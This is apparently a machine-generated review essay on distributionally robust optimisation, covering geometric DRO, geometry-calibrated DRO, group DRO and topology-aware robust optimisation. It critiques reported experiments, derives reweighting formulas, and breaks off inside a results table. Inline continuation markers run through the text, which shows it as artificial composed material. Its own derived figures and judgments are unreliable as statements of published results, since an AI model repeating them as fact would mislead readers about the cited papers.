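| GDRO | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.494 | 0.033 | 0.547 |

ERM relies on $V$, which reduces its error on the majority but greatly increases it on the other groups. KL-DRO and chi-squared DRO rely on $V$ somewhat less. GDRO has nearly the same error on every group, as expected of a model that ignores $V$, but this comes with a majority error of 0.493, which is 45 per cent higher than ERM's 0.339.

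On these figures, GDRO has a lower mean squared error than ERM only if the minority makes up more than about 20 per cent of future data, and a lower error than KL-DRO only if it makes up more than about 28 per cent. If the proportions stay as they were in training, ERM is clearly better.

A model that ignores $V$ scores about the same on all six test sets, and ERM's error ranges only from 0.843 to 0.892. The test sets therefore mostly repeat the result for the minority and add less evidence than six independent tests would.

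The flow reweighted the data very heavily. A linear model drops $V$ only if $V$ has no predictive value on balance, which requires the two groups to carry roughly equal weight. So the flow must have raised the minority's share from 5 per cent to near half, unless it also shifted weight to the majority points where $V$ was a poor guide.

Liu and colleagues describe two ways of generating the data. In the main text, they draw $V$ from a distribution centred on $Y$ or $-Y$. In the appendix, they draw $V$ independently and keep each point with a probability that falls as $V$ moves away from $Y$ or $-Y$. They probably used the second, which favours points with small outcomes and so reduces the noise. Under the first, the noise and the interaction term would give any linear model an error of at least 0.57 on one of the two groups, so GDRO could not have had an error of 0.49 on both.

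### Twenty bad labels

For the second run, Liu and colleagues picked 20 training points at random and raised their labels by one standard deviation of $Y$. These points are only 0.2 per cent of the sample, but KL-DRO lost nearly all its advantage over ERM on the test sets, and chi-squared DRO lost most of its own. GDRO's error rose from 0.494 to 0.547. In their plots, KL-DRO puts very heavy weights on the altered points, while GDRO raises the weights on those points only slightly and gives more weight to the minority.

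This is the most direct evidence for the neighbour rule, since Liu and colleagues designed it to prevent this failure. But twenty random points among 10,000 will rarely be neighbours. If an annotator had mislabelled every example of one kind, the bad points would form a high-loss region that the flow could not distinguish from a neglected minority. Two years later, in *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, the same group (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) named excessive focus on noisy samples as a probable root cause of over-pessimism.

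To check that the weights follow the graph, Liu and colleagues measured their Dirichlet energy, which is the sum over edges of the squared difference between the weights at the two ends. Low energy means that neighbours have similar weights. Any method can get low energy by barely changing the weights, so they plotted the energy against the relative entropy between the new weights and equal ones. At the same relative entropy, GDRO's weights had much lower energy than KL-DRO's. The plot has GDRO curves for $\beta = 1$, 0.1 and 0.01.

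Moving weight only between neighbours does not guarantee this result. In the six-point example of the previous section, one step of the flow gives an energy of 0.013, while the KL reweighting with equal relative entropy gives 0.007. The flow's weights are rougher there because it raises the mislabelled point's weight by lowering its neighbour's. In the regression, KL-DRO's tall spikes in weight on isolated bad points presumably outweigh this effect. The difference must also vanish if the flow runs for long enough on a connected graph, because its weights then become those of KL-DRO.

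A plot of test error against relative entropy would have been a more useful comparison. Liu and colleagues do not report the radii they gave the baselines, so some of GDRO's lead could come from a better-chosen amount of reweighting. The doubt is greatest for Wasserstein DRO. Its test errors in this simulation are within 0.002 of ERM's on every test set, so its radius may have been too small to change the fit. Liu and colleagues instead attribute its weak results to its ambiguity set, which they think is too flexible to be made large.

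### Five, twenty and a hundred neighbours

The GDRO results in the table come from a graph with $k = 5$. Liu and colleagues also tried two larger values of $k$ in the run without bad labels.

| | Majority | Minority | Mean of six test sets | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDRO, $k = 5$ | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.494 | 0.033 |
| GDRO, $k = 20$ | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.036 |
| GDRO, $k = 100$ | 0.379 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.286 |
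| KL-DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.319 |

Results change little between 5 and 20 neighbours. At 100, GDRO's lead over KL-DRO on the test sets shrinks from 0.22 to 0.04, and the two groups begin to merge on the graph. The minority group has only 500 points, so 100 neighbours is a fifth of the group, and many of a minority point's links probably lead into the majority.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GDRO performs stably for a large range of $k$. That seems too strong, since only two values worked well, on one dataset, and none were tested between 20 and 100. The largest $k$ that works presumably depends on the size of the minority group. In a group of 50 points, even $k = 20$ would be two fifths of the group. They also don't state whether they kept the stopping time $T$ fixed. Extra edges speed up the flow, so with the same $T$ the flow would have gone further at $k = 100$, and some of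 the deterioration may come from running it too long.

### Simulations in two and 300 dimensions

Liu and colleagues describe a smaller simulation in their appendix, with a stable feature $S$ and a misleading one. The outcome $Y$ is $5S + S^2$ plus noise. The misleading feature is $Y$ plus noise for most points and $-0.1\,Y$ plus noise for a minority. When the minority was 1 per cent of the points, the mean error over six test sets was 7.14 for ERM, 2.67 for KL-DRO and 1.76 for GDRO. A linear model with no intercept that used only $S$ would have a root-mean-square error of about 1.73, so GDRO again seems to have ignored the misleading feature.

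In the test sets, that feature is $Y$ times a factor between $-3$ and $3$, plus noise. Five of the six factors never occur in training, and most points in the test sets with those factors lie where there are no training data. These test sets are therefore outside GDRO's ambiguity set, and its guarantee does not apply to them. GDRO still does well because the fitted model no longer uses the one feature that changes. This is possible because the model is linear and has a reliable alternative feature, and it would be unwise to expect the same elsewhere.

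The next simulation imitates high-dimensional data with a simple low-dimensional structure. Each example starts as ten numbers. Five are scattered around the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and five around an attribute that agrees with the label in 85 per cent of the training examples. A random matrix then turns the ten numbers into 300. In one test set the attribute agrees with the label half the time, and in the other it never does. The classifier is always linear, and accuracies are averages over ten random matrices.

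| | Agrees half the time | Never agrees | Never agrees, 4% of training labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.573 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.576 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| KL-DRO | 0.654 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.734 | 0.644 | 0.554 |
| GDRO | 0.768 | 0.767 | 0.703 |

GDRO beats KL-DRO by a wide margin and chi-squared DRO by a smaller one. But these scores are inconsistent with the stated settings. Liu and colleagues give a variance of 1.0 for the first five numbers, and at that variance those numbers alone identify the label 98.7 per cent of the time. Given a reasonable sample, a linear classifier trained by plain ERM should then exceed 90 per cent on both test sets, but the table reports 15 per cent on one of them. The noise may have been larger than stated, or some other part of the setup may differ. The ranking could well stay the same after a correction, but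 the description does not give enough information to confirm this.

The simulation is also a weak test of whether the method follows a manifold. Multiplying by a matrix puts the data on a flat ten-dimensional sheet, and a straight line between two points on the sheet stays on it. The argument that straight-line transport passes through empty space therefore doesn't apply here.

### Digits, radar returns, census records and proteins

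Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, and the task is to decide whether a digit is below five. Liu and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, then coloured the digits so that colour opposed the label in 85 per cent of the 5,000 training images. In the test set, colour always agrees with the label. A classifier that learned to use only colour would therefore be right on 85 per cent of the training images and none of the test images, while one that used only shape would be right on at most about 80 per cent of each set, assuming that the test labels contain the same noise.

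The Ionosphere dataset contains radar returns, each with 34 measurements, that a classifier has to sort into good and bad. The two classes are equally common in this experiment, but ERM is much less accurate on the bad returns. The table gives accuracies for both datasets. The row for EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) appears only in the appendix. EIIL infers groups from the data and trains a predictor to work equally well in all of them. It is the only baseline apart from ERM that is not a form of DRO.

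| | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | Ionosphere, easy class | Ionosphere, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.952 | 0.481 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 1.000 | 0.335 | 0.944 | 0.630 |
| KL-DRO | 1.000 | 0.287 | 0.984 | 0.630 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.839 | 0.420 | 0.976 | 0.519 |
| EIIL | 0.740 | 0.596 | – | – |
| GDRO | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.962 | 0.741 |

On Colored MNIST, GDRO's test accuracy of 0.696 is far above ERM's 0.116, ten points above EIIL's, and not very far from the ceiling of about 0.8. Differences in training accuracy make the comparison harder to interpret. The networks trained with KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO fit every label, including the flipped ones, while the others fell well short. A model can exceed 80 per cent on this training set only by using colour or memorising noise, so a method may look robust just because its training stopped early.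 Liu and colleagues give the batch size and learning rate but do not explain how they decided when to stop training each method.

On Ionosphere, GDRO raises accuracy on the hard class from ERM's 0.481 to 0.741 and does slightly better than ERM on the easy class too. All the hard-class accuracies are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set has 27 hard-class examples. If so, GDRO classified only three more radar returns in that class correctly than the next-best methods did, which is too few to rank the methods with any confidence.

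The other two datasets have naturally occurring subgroups. The census data come from US surveys and are used to predict income, public health insurance coverage and commuting time. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 people from one state and fewer from another, then measured accuracy on the second state. For HIV-1, the task is to predict whether a viral enzyme will cut a chain of eight amino acids. The training data combine two collections, with 33 per cent positive examples in the larger and 16 per cent in the smaller. The test set has balanced classes. Liu and colleagues give the results of both experiments only as plots, and report that GDRO beats the baselines on both, most clearly when the minority is smallest.

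### What the graph was made of

Liu and colleagues do not state in the paper or its appendix which features they used to find neighbours. They define the training distribution over inputs alone, their drawings of the regression graph show input features, and they list Colored MNIST as having 2,352 dimensions, which is 28 by 28 pixels in three colour channels. They write that GDRO is compatible with any method for learning a manifold or a graph, but they mention no trained encoder. The graph therefore probably joins points that are close in the raw inputs. If so, their results are evidence about neighbours in raw features, and it is still unclear whether embeddings would do better or worse.

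Raw pixels may suit Colored MNIST unusually well. If each digit occupies a single colour channel, two digits of different colours have no nonzero values in common and are far apart, so a red seven's neighbours will mostly be other red sevens. Since colour and digit together largely define the minority, the graph would come close to grouping the images correctly before any training. Distances between raw inputs suit the HIV-1 data less well. Each chain is a vector of 160 zeros and ones, and the distance between two chains depends only on how many of the eight amino acids differ. Many chains are therefore exactly the same distance from a given one, so the choice of the $k$ nearest is partly arbitrary.

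Building the graph took little computation at this scale. Liu and colleagues built it once from the training data, before training began. For most datasets they found the neighbours by exact search, which compares every pair of points, or about 50 million pairs for the 10,000-point regression. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so a million points would need 500 billion comparisons. For Colored MNIST they used NN-Descent, an approximate method that starts from random neighbours and repeatedly improves them by checking the neighbours of each point's neighbours. This avoids most of the comparisons but can miss some true neighbours. A graph built from the embeddings of a network still in training would also need rebuilding as the embeddings changed, but none of these experiments used such a graph.

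Liu and colleagues leave the choice of features unclear, and they also do not explain how they chose $T$, $\beta$ or $k$ for the comparisons. In the paper's reproducibility checklist, they answer that all training details are in the appendix, which gives the network sizes, batch size and learning rate but no selection procedure. This is a serious omission for a method meant to handle unknown shifts, because someone who tunes on data from the shifted distribution already knows what the shift is.

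On the same checklist, they say they did not release code and left out error bars because these were "quite small". The two regression runs give some idea of the variation. ERM's error at $r = -2.7$ rose from 0.843 to 0.882 between them, although 20 bad labels in 10,000 should hardly affect an unweighted fit. GDRO's lead of more than 0.3 there is much too large to be chance, but the difference between $k = 5$ and $k = 20$ could be.

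The models were also small. The simulations and census tasks all used linear models, and the largest network had two hidden layers of 128 units. Liu and colleagues write that GDRO also works with deep networks, but they didn't test any as large as those people now use for images or text.

### Data off the graph, and outside checks

Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that GDRO is limited to new distributions on the manifold of the training data, such as those with changed group proportions or classes of unequal difficulty. They consider data entirely off that manifold an intrinsically hard problem and leave it to future work. They note that learning under arbitrary changes of support is known to be intractable, and that methods that handle some of these changes use unlabelled examples from the new distribution and still need it to be close to the old one.

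One of the conference's reviewers had raised this point. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a study of how people judge referees' reports, reprints the review as one of its test items. The reviewer rated the paper a weak accept and found the method well motivated, but objected that data from unseen distributions may lie off the manifold. The reviewer also worried about re-estimating the graph at every iteration, though Liu and colleagues don't do this, and asked for baselines from outside DRO. The EIIL baseline on Colored MNIST partly meets that request.

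A limited search found no replication by another group and no independent comparison with GDRO since 2022. Interest in the general approach has continued, and Huang and Ding (2025) developed their own manifold-based method in *An Effective Manifold-based Optimization Method for Distributionally Robust Classification*. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library with 14 DRO formulations, which provides common software for the baselines. An outside group could use it to rerun the 2022 comparisons with every method tuned in the same way, but would first need to settle which features to build the graph from.

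## Correcting the worst case for mislabelled and noisy points

GDRO restricts where weight can go, but its flow still increases the weighted loss, so a mislabelled point gains weight as long as its neighbours have any left to transfer. Liu and colleagues changed the objective in geometry-calibrated DRO (GCDRO), a regression method presented at ICML in 2024, after a short version at a NeurIPS workshop the year before. They think noisy samples probably cause over-pessimism, which they associate with low-confidence predictions, poor parameter estimates and poor generalisation. GCDRO adds "calibration terms" to the objective, which use the geometry of the data to reduce the influence of noisy samples.

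### How noise takes over the worst case

A sample can be noisy because someone recorded the wrong label, or because the outcome was correct but happened to fall far from its expected value. The second kind is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that a linear model is exactly right, that the data contain no hidden groups, and that each outcome is the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. At the true parameters the residual $r$ is pure noise and the squared loss is $r^2$. KL-DRO reweights each point in proportion to $\exp(r^2/\gamma)$, which turns the noise into another Gaussian with variance

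$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - 2\sigma^2/\gamma}.$$

The worst case is therefore the training distribution with noisier outcomes. No choice of parameters can reduce that noise, so preparing for it brings no benefit.

It does make the estimates worse. For a fixed $\gamma$, KL-DRO minimises the average of $\exp(r^2/\gamma)$, so a few large residuals pull hard on the fit. With $a = \sigma^2/\gamma$, the usual large-sample theory for such estimators gives parameter estimates whose variance is

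$$\frac{(1-2a)^3}{(1-4a)^{3/2}}$$

times that of ordinary least squares. At $\gamma = 5\sigma^2$ this factor is 2.4, so KL-DRO needs 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. The corresponding KL radius is only 0.078, little more than it takes to triple the share of a 5 per cent minority. At a radius of 0.153, which would raise that minority to about 21 per cent, the formula gives an infinite variance. A modeller who picks a radius with a small group in mind can easily end up in this range.

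Noise lowers confidence in classification in the same way. If the right answer for some inputs is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, ordinary training under log loss predicts a probability of 0.9. KL-DRO gives extra weight to the 10 per cent of cases where the answer is "no", and with $\gamma = 1$ its best prediction is 0.75, which gives the same class but the wrong probability.

*DORO* (2021), short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, reports that DRO also performed poorly and trained very unstably on real tasks with modern datasets, and identifies sensitivity to outliers as one key direct cause. It credits several earlier papers with raising the issue. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because with the 0-1 loss DRO ranks classifiers exactly as ERM does even if every label is correct.

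### Energy, temperature and entropy

Liu and colleagues connect their objective to the Helmholtz free energy, a quantity from physics that a system kept at constant temperature tends to minimise. It is

$$F = U - TS,$$

where $U$ is the average energy, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the entropy, which measures how evenly the system spreads over its possible states. At low temperature, the system settles into the states of lowest energy. At high temperature, entropy dominates and it spreads out.

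In DRO, each training point plays the part of a state and its weight $p_i$ is the probability of that state. The energy of a point is minus its loss, so the points with the highest losses are the ones with the lowest energy. The entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ and the temperature is the coefficient $\beta$ in front of it. This gives

$$F(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ell_i + \beta \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is GDRO's objective $R$ with its sign reversed.

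The weights that minimise $F$ are the Gibbs weights at which GDRO's flow ends, $p_i = \exp(\ell_i/\beta)/Z$ with $Z = \sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\beta)$. The minimum itself also has a closed form. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the equivalent result for uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models, and the steps carry over to losses after a change of sign. Substituting $\log p_i = \ell_i/\beta - \log Z$ into $F$ cancels the weighted losses and leaves $F = -\beta \log Z$. Measuring entropy relative to equal weights adds only a constant, and the penalised worst-case loss is then

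$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(\ell_i/\beta)\right).$$

In the six-point example from the earlier sections, this is 0.98 at $\beta = 10$, 1.58 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.82 at $\beta = 0.1$. The example has three majority points with a loss of 0.2, two minority points with a loss of 1 and one mislabelled point with a loss of 3, so the ordinary average is 0.93 and the largest loss is 3.

Liu and colleagues say that their free-energy risk can extend to standard DRO methods, and several correspondences are easy to derive. A very high temperature keeps the weights equal and gives ERM, while zero temperature puts all the weight on the largest loss. Temperatures in between give KL-DRO in its penalised form. Replacing the entropy with $-\sum_i p_i^2$ gives the chi-squared version. Penalised Wasserstein DRO also fits if mass can move to new locations. Moving mass from $\hat z$ to $z$ has energy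 $\lambda\, d(z, \hat z) - \ell(z)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. At zero temperature, mass moves to wherever this energy is lowest.

The analogy with physics shows why tuning the radius cannot solve the noise problem, though it adds no new guarantee. In KL-DRO, changing the radius amounts to changing the temperature, and at every temperature a point with a loss of 3 gets more weight than a point with a loss of 1. A method can reverse that order only by changing the energies.

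### Changing the energies with the graph

The crudest change is to discard the fixed fraction of points with the highest losses and apply DRO to the rest, without using any geometry. In the six-point example, discarding one point removes the mislabelled one, and KL reweighting with $\beta = 1$ then gives the minority 0.597 of the weight. This works only because the mislabelled point has the highest loss. If the minority points had a loss of 3 and the mislabelled point a loss of 1, discarding the top third would remove the entire minority.

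A geometric correction compares each point with its neighbours. The term below is a simple illustration of the idea, and GCDRO's own calibration terms may differ from it. Define the roughness of a point as the average squared difference between its loss and its neighbours' losses,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j \sim i} (\ell_i - \ell_j)^2,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of its neighbours. Adding $\alpha s_i$ to the energy of each point changes the weights to

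$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ell_i - \alpha s_i}{\beta}\right).$$

A point with a high loss still gets more weight, but less so when the losses nearby are low. In the example, the mislabelled point has a roughness of 7.84. The minority points have 0.32 and 0, because they are next to each other and one of them is next to the majority. The table gives the weights at $\beta = 1$.

| | Mislabelled point 6 | Minority points 4 and 5 | Clean point 1 |
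|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| KL | 0.688 | 0.186 | 0.042 |
| KL after discarding the highest loss | 0 | 0.597 | 0.134 |
| Roughness term, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.191 | 0.518 | 0.056 |
| Roughness term, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.049 | 0.623 | 0.041 |

The roughness term also works in the case where discarding failed. When the losses of the minority and the mislabelled point are swapped, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the minority 0.83 of the weight. In both cases, the term also downweights some clean data. In the original example, point 1 is a clean majority point next to the mislabelled one, so its roughness is 2.61, and at $\alpha = 0.3$ it gets less than half the weight of point 2, which has the same loss.

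In regression, such a term can distinguish a region where the model is systematically wrong from one where outcomes are only noisy. Suppose the model's predictions in one region are always 2 too low. Every squared loss there is 4, so the roughness inside the region is zero. In another region the model is right on average, but the noise has variance 4. The average loss is again 4, but two neighbours with independent Gaussian noise have an expected squared difference in loss of 64. Better parameters could reduce the losses only in the first region, so DRO should concentrate there.

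The test fails if the noise always has the same size. If outcomes fall either 2 above or 2 below the prediction at random, every squared loss is 4 and the region looks smooth. Comparing signed residuals instead of losses would detect the noise.

### Computing the weights and updating the model

Liu and colleagues find the weights with a gradient flow in Wasserstein space, a tool GDRO also uses. They describe the resulting algorithm for the minimax problem as approximate, with a bounded error ratio. In GDRO, the corresponding ratio was the share of the possible gain that the flow missed. Such a bound limits how far the computed weights fall short of maximising the objective. It does not guarantee that the objective can distinguish a bad label from a hard example, so even a perfect solver could suppress the wrong points.

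Putting geometry into the objective removes one weakness of GDRO, where the graph mattered only if the user stopped the flow early. With the roughness term, the final weights depend on $s_i$, and running the flow for longer does not erase the correction. For this term, the modeller can skip the flow and compute the weights directly from a formula, which also lets a minority in its own component gain weight. A term that multiplies the weights of neighbouring points together would usually have no such formula and would need an iterative method.

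If the model update treated the whole expression as a single minimax objective, the model would minimise $\ell_i - \alpha s_i$, which it can do by making $s_i$ larger. For a point whose loss exceeds that of all its neighbours by $g$, the contribution is proportional to $g - \alpha g^2$ plus a constant. This falls as $g$ rises beyond $1/(2\alpha)$, so gradient descent would then increase the loss on that point. Using the corrected weights in an ordinary weighted loss avoids this, but training then no longer solves a single minimax problem, so guarantees for minimax training don't automatically apply.

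The right $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the losses. Halving every loss halves the loss term but quarters the roughness. An $\alpha$ that suppresses bad labels early in training may therefore have little effect once the losses have fallen, unless the modeller rescales it.

### A rare example among well-fitted neighbours

Suppose instead that the label on point 6 is correct and that the point is the only example of a rare group. The losses and edges don't change, so the calculation is the same. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correction gives the point a weight of 0.049, compared with 0.688 under KL and 0.167 under ERM, so the rare group would be better off with ERM.

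The roughness term shares this problem with every rule that uses only the losses and the graph, because such a rule must treat two points alike if they have the same loss and equivalent positions in the graph. Methods without a graph face a more general form of the same limit. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) allows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data to be arbitrarily wrong, in addition to the small movements that a Wasserstein ball covers. It proves bounds on the excess risk that are the best possible in the worst case, and removes some of their dependence on dimension when the loss depends only on a few features of the data. But if up to 5 per cent of the data may be corrupt, a group that makes up 3 per cent could be either real or corrupt. The observed data are the same in both cases, so no method can protect a real group and ignore a corrupt one without a further assumption.

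Geometry supplies one, which is that members of a real group are close to each other and bad labels are scattered. How much this helps depends on the share $h$ of a point's neighbours that belong to its own group. If those neighbours have the same high loss and the others have a loss lower by $g$, the roughness is $(1-h)g^2$. The point then gets less weight than a well-fitted point in smooth surroundings whenever

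$$g > \frac{1}{\alpha(1-h)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is a gap of 2 for a point with no neighbours from its own group, 4 if half its neighbours are from its group, and 10 if four fifths are. A point whose neighbours are all from its group is never suppressed.

If the features used to find neighbours do not separate a 5 per cent minority from the majority at all, only about 5 per cent of a minority point's neighbours will belong to the minority. With five neighbours per point, roughly 77 per cent of minority points would have no minority neighbours, and the correction would treat them exactly like random labelling errors with the same loss. Very small groups are at risk even with ideal features. In a group of five, a point has at most four neighbours from its own group, so with $k = 20$ the share $h$ cannot exceed 0.2 and the limit rises only from 2 to 2.5. Using fewer neighbours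 helps such groups but also makes a small cluster of bad labels look more like a real group.

Liu and colleagues report that GCDRO outperformed conventional DRO methods in their experiments. That is evidence that reducing the weight on noisy samples helps, but the average score could improve even if predictions for isolated minority points got worse, because those points are few and conventional DRO puts so much weight on noise. A direct test would scatter a small genuine group among majority points, corrupt the labels of an equal number of other points so that both sets start with similar losses, and report the error on the genuine group separately. It should also include ERM, because a suppressed group can end up with less weight than it has in ordinary training. A limited search found no published reply to or critique of GCDRO.

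Knowing the groups removes much of the ambiguity. In *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues study a single neuron trained with squared loss when the labels contain arbitrary noise and the group proportions may shift. The learner can draw samples from each of $K$ groups separately, and the worst case ranges only over mixtures of those groups. The worst case can therefore raise a mislabelled point's weight only by raising the weight of its whole group.

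## Joining groups of data instead of single points

Like the grouped method of Hu and colleagues, group DRO changes only the proportions of $m$ known groups in the worst case, but it allows any proportions. With $L_e(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $e$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q \in \Delta_m}\ \sum_e q_e L_e(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\ \max_e\ L_e(\theta),$$

where $\Delta_m$ contains every set of $m$ non-negative weights that sum to one. The two sides are equal because no weighted average of the group losses can exceed the largest of them. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model does not.

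Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographed birds on backgrounds of land or water. The smallest of its four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. With strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting every training image, group DRO raised test accuracy on the worst group from 63.7 per cent under ERM to 91.4, while average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.5. Sampling all four groups equally often gave 88.0 on the worst group, so most of the gain over ERM came from knowing the groups. In a language task, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM on the worst group (64.8 per cent against 66.4), while group DRO reached 77.7.

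*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the guarantee covers only new data that are a mixture of the training groups. Data from a new hospital or region seldom meet this condition. Group labels also don't show which groups resemble each other. In *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Qiao and Peng (2023) try to supply that information with topology-aware robust optimisation (TRO), which uses a graph whose nodes are whole groups. They argue that the group with the highest loss may be only weakly related to the unseen groups, and that training should also favour "influential" groups, which they identify from the graph.

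### Building the graph

If the relations between groups are known, the user draws the edges, for example between US states that share a border. Otherwise, TRO learns the edges from the training data.

1. Train an ordinary ERM network and take the feature vector $f(x_i)$ that it assigns to each training point. The affinity between two points is $K_{ij} = \exp(-\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|^2/\sigma^2)$.
2. Divide each $K_{ij}$ by the sums of rows $i$ and $j$, then rescale every row to sum to one. The resulting matrix $P$ holds the step probabilities of a random walk over the data. For a group $e$ with $n_e$ points, compute $\mu_e^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n_e} P^t \mathbf{1}_e$, where $\mathbf{1}_e$ is 1 for points in the group and 0 elsewhere. Entry $i$ is the probability that a walk of $t$ steps from point $i$ ends in group $e$, divided by the group's size.
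3. Compare the groups over walks of 1, 2, 4 and up to $2^K$ steps:

$$W(e, e') = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big\| T_k(e) - T_k(e') \big\|_1 ,$$

where $T_k(e) = 2^{-(K-k-1)\alpha}\big(\mu_e^{(2^{k+1})} - \mu_e^{(2^k)}\big)$ for $k < K$, and $T_K(e) = \mu_e^{(2^K)}$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between short and long walks.

4. Join two groups if the distance between them is below a threshold.

The sum in step 3 replaces the Wasserstein distance between groups, with geodesic distance as the cost of moving mass. It takes much less computation. For $m$ groups and $n$ points, the work grows roughly as $mn$ instead of $m^2n^3$. Qiao and Peng do not describe step 4 in the paper, but it appears in the code they released for their synthetic data. The code sets the threshold at a percentile of the distances, the 80th for one dataset and the 40th for the other.

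### Using centrality to limit the mixture

TRO measures influence by betweenness centrality, which counts how often a group lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$c_e = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma(s,t \mid e)}{\sigma(s,t)}, \qquad p_e = \frac{\exp(c_e)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(c_{e'})}.$$

Here $\sigma(s,t)$ is the number of shortest paths between groups $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma(s,t \mid e)$ is the number that pass through $e$. In a learned graph, $s$ and $t$ are both training groups. In a known graph, $s$ is a training group and $t$ is a test group, so the user must know where the test groups lie.

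The centralities give a prior weight $p_e$ for each group, and the worst-case mixture has to stay near it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q \in \Delta_m}\ \sum_e q_e L_e(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q, p) \le \tau ,$$

where $D$ is the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance. In practice, Qiao and Peng replace the constraint with a penalty of size $\lambda$ and alternate between updating the model and updating $q$. If the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|q - p\|^2$, which is the form their code uses, and no weight reaches zero, the solution for $q$ is

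$$q_e = p_e + \frac{L_e - \bar L}{\lambda},$$

where $\bar L$ is the plain average of the group losses. A very large $\lambda$ fixes the weights at the prior, and a very small one gives group DRO.

PACS is an image dataset with four domains: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. With cartoons as the test domain, the learned graph in the paper is a chain of the other three with art in the middle. Art lies on the only path between photos and sketches, so art has centrality 1 and the other two have 0. This gives a prior of 0.576 for art and 0.212 for each of the others. Suppose the loss is 1.2 on sketches and 0.3 on the other two. Group DRO puts all the weight on sketches. With $\lambda = 2$, TRO gives sketches 0.512, art 0.426 and photos 0.062. Art keeps a large share despite its low loss because the model's performance on it is supposed to matter more for unseen domains.

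The edges serve only to compute the prior. Unlike in GDRO, weight does not flow along them, so an isolated group can still gain weight if its loss is high. If every pair of groups is joined, no group lies between others, so the prior is uniform and the graph has no effect.

The prior can be fragile when there are few groups. For a synthetic dataset with six training groups, the released code lists a centrality of 0.4 for one group and zero for the rest. With the 80th-percentile threshold, these values fit only one graph, in which five groups are all joined to each other and the sixth has a single edge, to the group with nonzero centrality. That group is "influential" only because it is the sole neighbour of an outlier. Its weight also depends on the formula for the prior. The softmax above gives it 0.23 of the weight if the input is the normalised centrality of 0.4, but 0.92 if the input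 is the raw count of 4 paths. The code instead divides by the sum, which gives the group all the weight.

### The bound for an unseen group

Qiao and Peng prove that the training algorithm converges for convex losses, and that it reaches a near-stationary point for non-convex ones. Their Theorem 3 concerns new groups. Let $P$ be the distribution of an unseen group, $\Lambda$ the set of weightings that the constraint allows, and $P_\Lambda$ the corresponding mixture of training groups. If the loss never exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model $f$ satisfies

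$$R_P(f) \le R_{\hat P_\Lambda}(f, q) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}, \Lambda) + B\,D(P \,\|\, P_\Lambda) + B\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{|\Lambda|}{\delta}} .$$

The left side is the expected loss on the unseen group. The terms on the right are the loss on the training mixture, a measure of how easily the model family fits random noise (the Rademacher complexity), the distance from the unseen group to the mixture, and an allowance for chance.

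Qiao and Peng claim that their bound is lower than DRO's. Narrowing $\Lambda$ shrinks the complexity and chance terms, but the nearest allowed mixture is then at least as far from $P$ as before. The total falls if the central groups resemble the unseen one, as the method assumes. This assumption can't be checked during training, because no data from $P$ is available.

They describe the bound as tight when $P$ is a mixture of the training groups, i.e. lies in their convex hull. Group DRO already has a guarantee in that case. The test groups in their experiments are also unlikely to be such mixtures, for example when the training groups are temperatures in eastern states and the test group is temperatures in a western state.

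The statement also has technical gaps. Since $m$ is the number of groups, the chance term alone is $0.71B$ for three groups at 95 per cent confidence, even if only one weighting is allowed. A ball of weightings contains infinitely many, so $|\Lambda|$ must refer to a finite approximation that the theorem does not define. The appendix does not prove this theorem, though it does prove the convergence theorems.

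### Accuracy on unseen groups

The table gives the main results from *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. DG-15 and DG-60 are synthetic classification tasks with 15 and 60 groups of 100 points, and six groups in each task are used for training. In the temperature tasks, a model predicts six months of temperatures from the previous six. It trains on 24 US states and is tested on the other 24. In the flood task, a model marks water in satellite images. It trains on images from ten flood events and is tested on images from an eleventh. The score for this task is the overlap between the predicted and true water areas, divided by their union. REx (risk extrapolation) is a baseline that penalises differences in loss between groups.

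| | DG-15, accuracy (%) | DG-60, accuracy (%) | East to west, squared error | North to south, squared error | New flood, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.00 | 76.02 | 1.716 | 1.426 | 0.430 |
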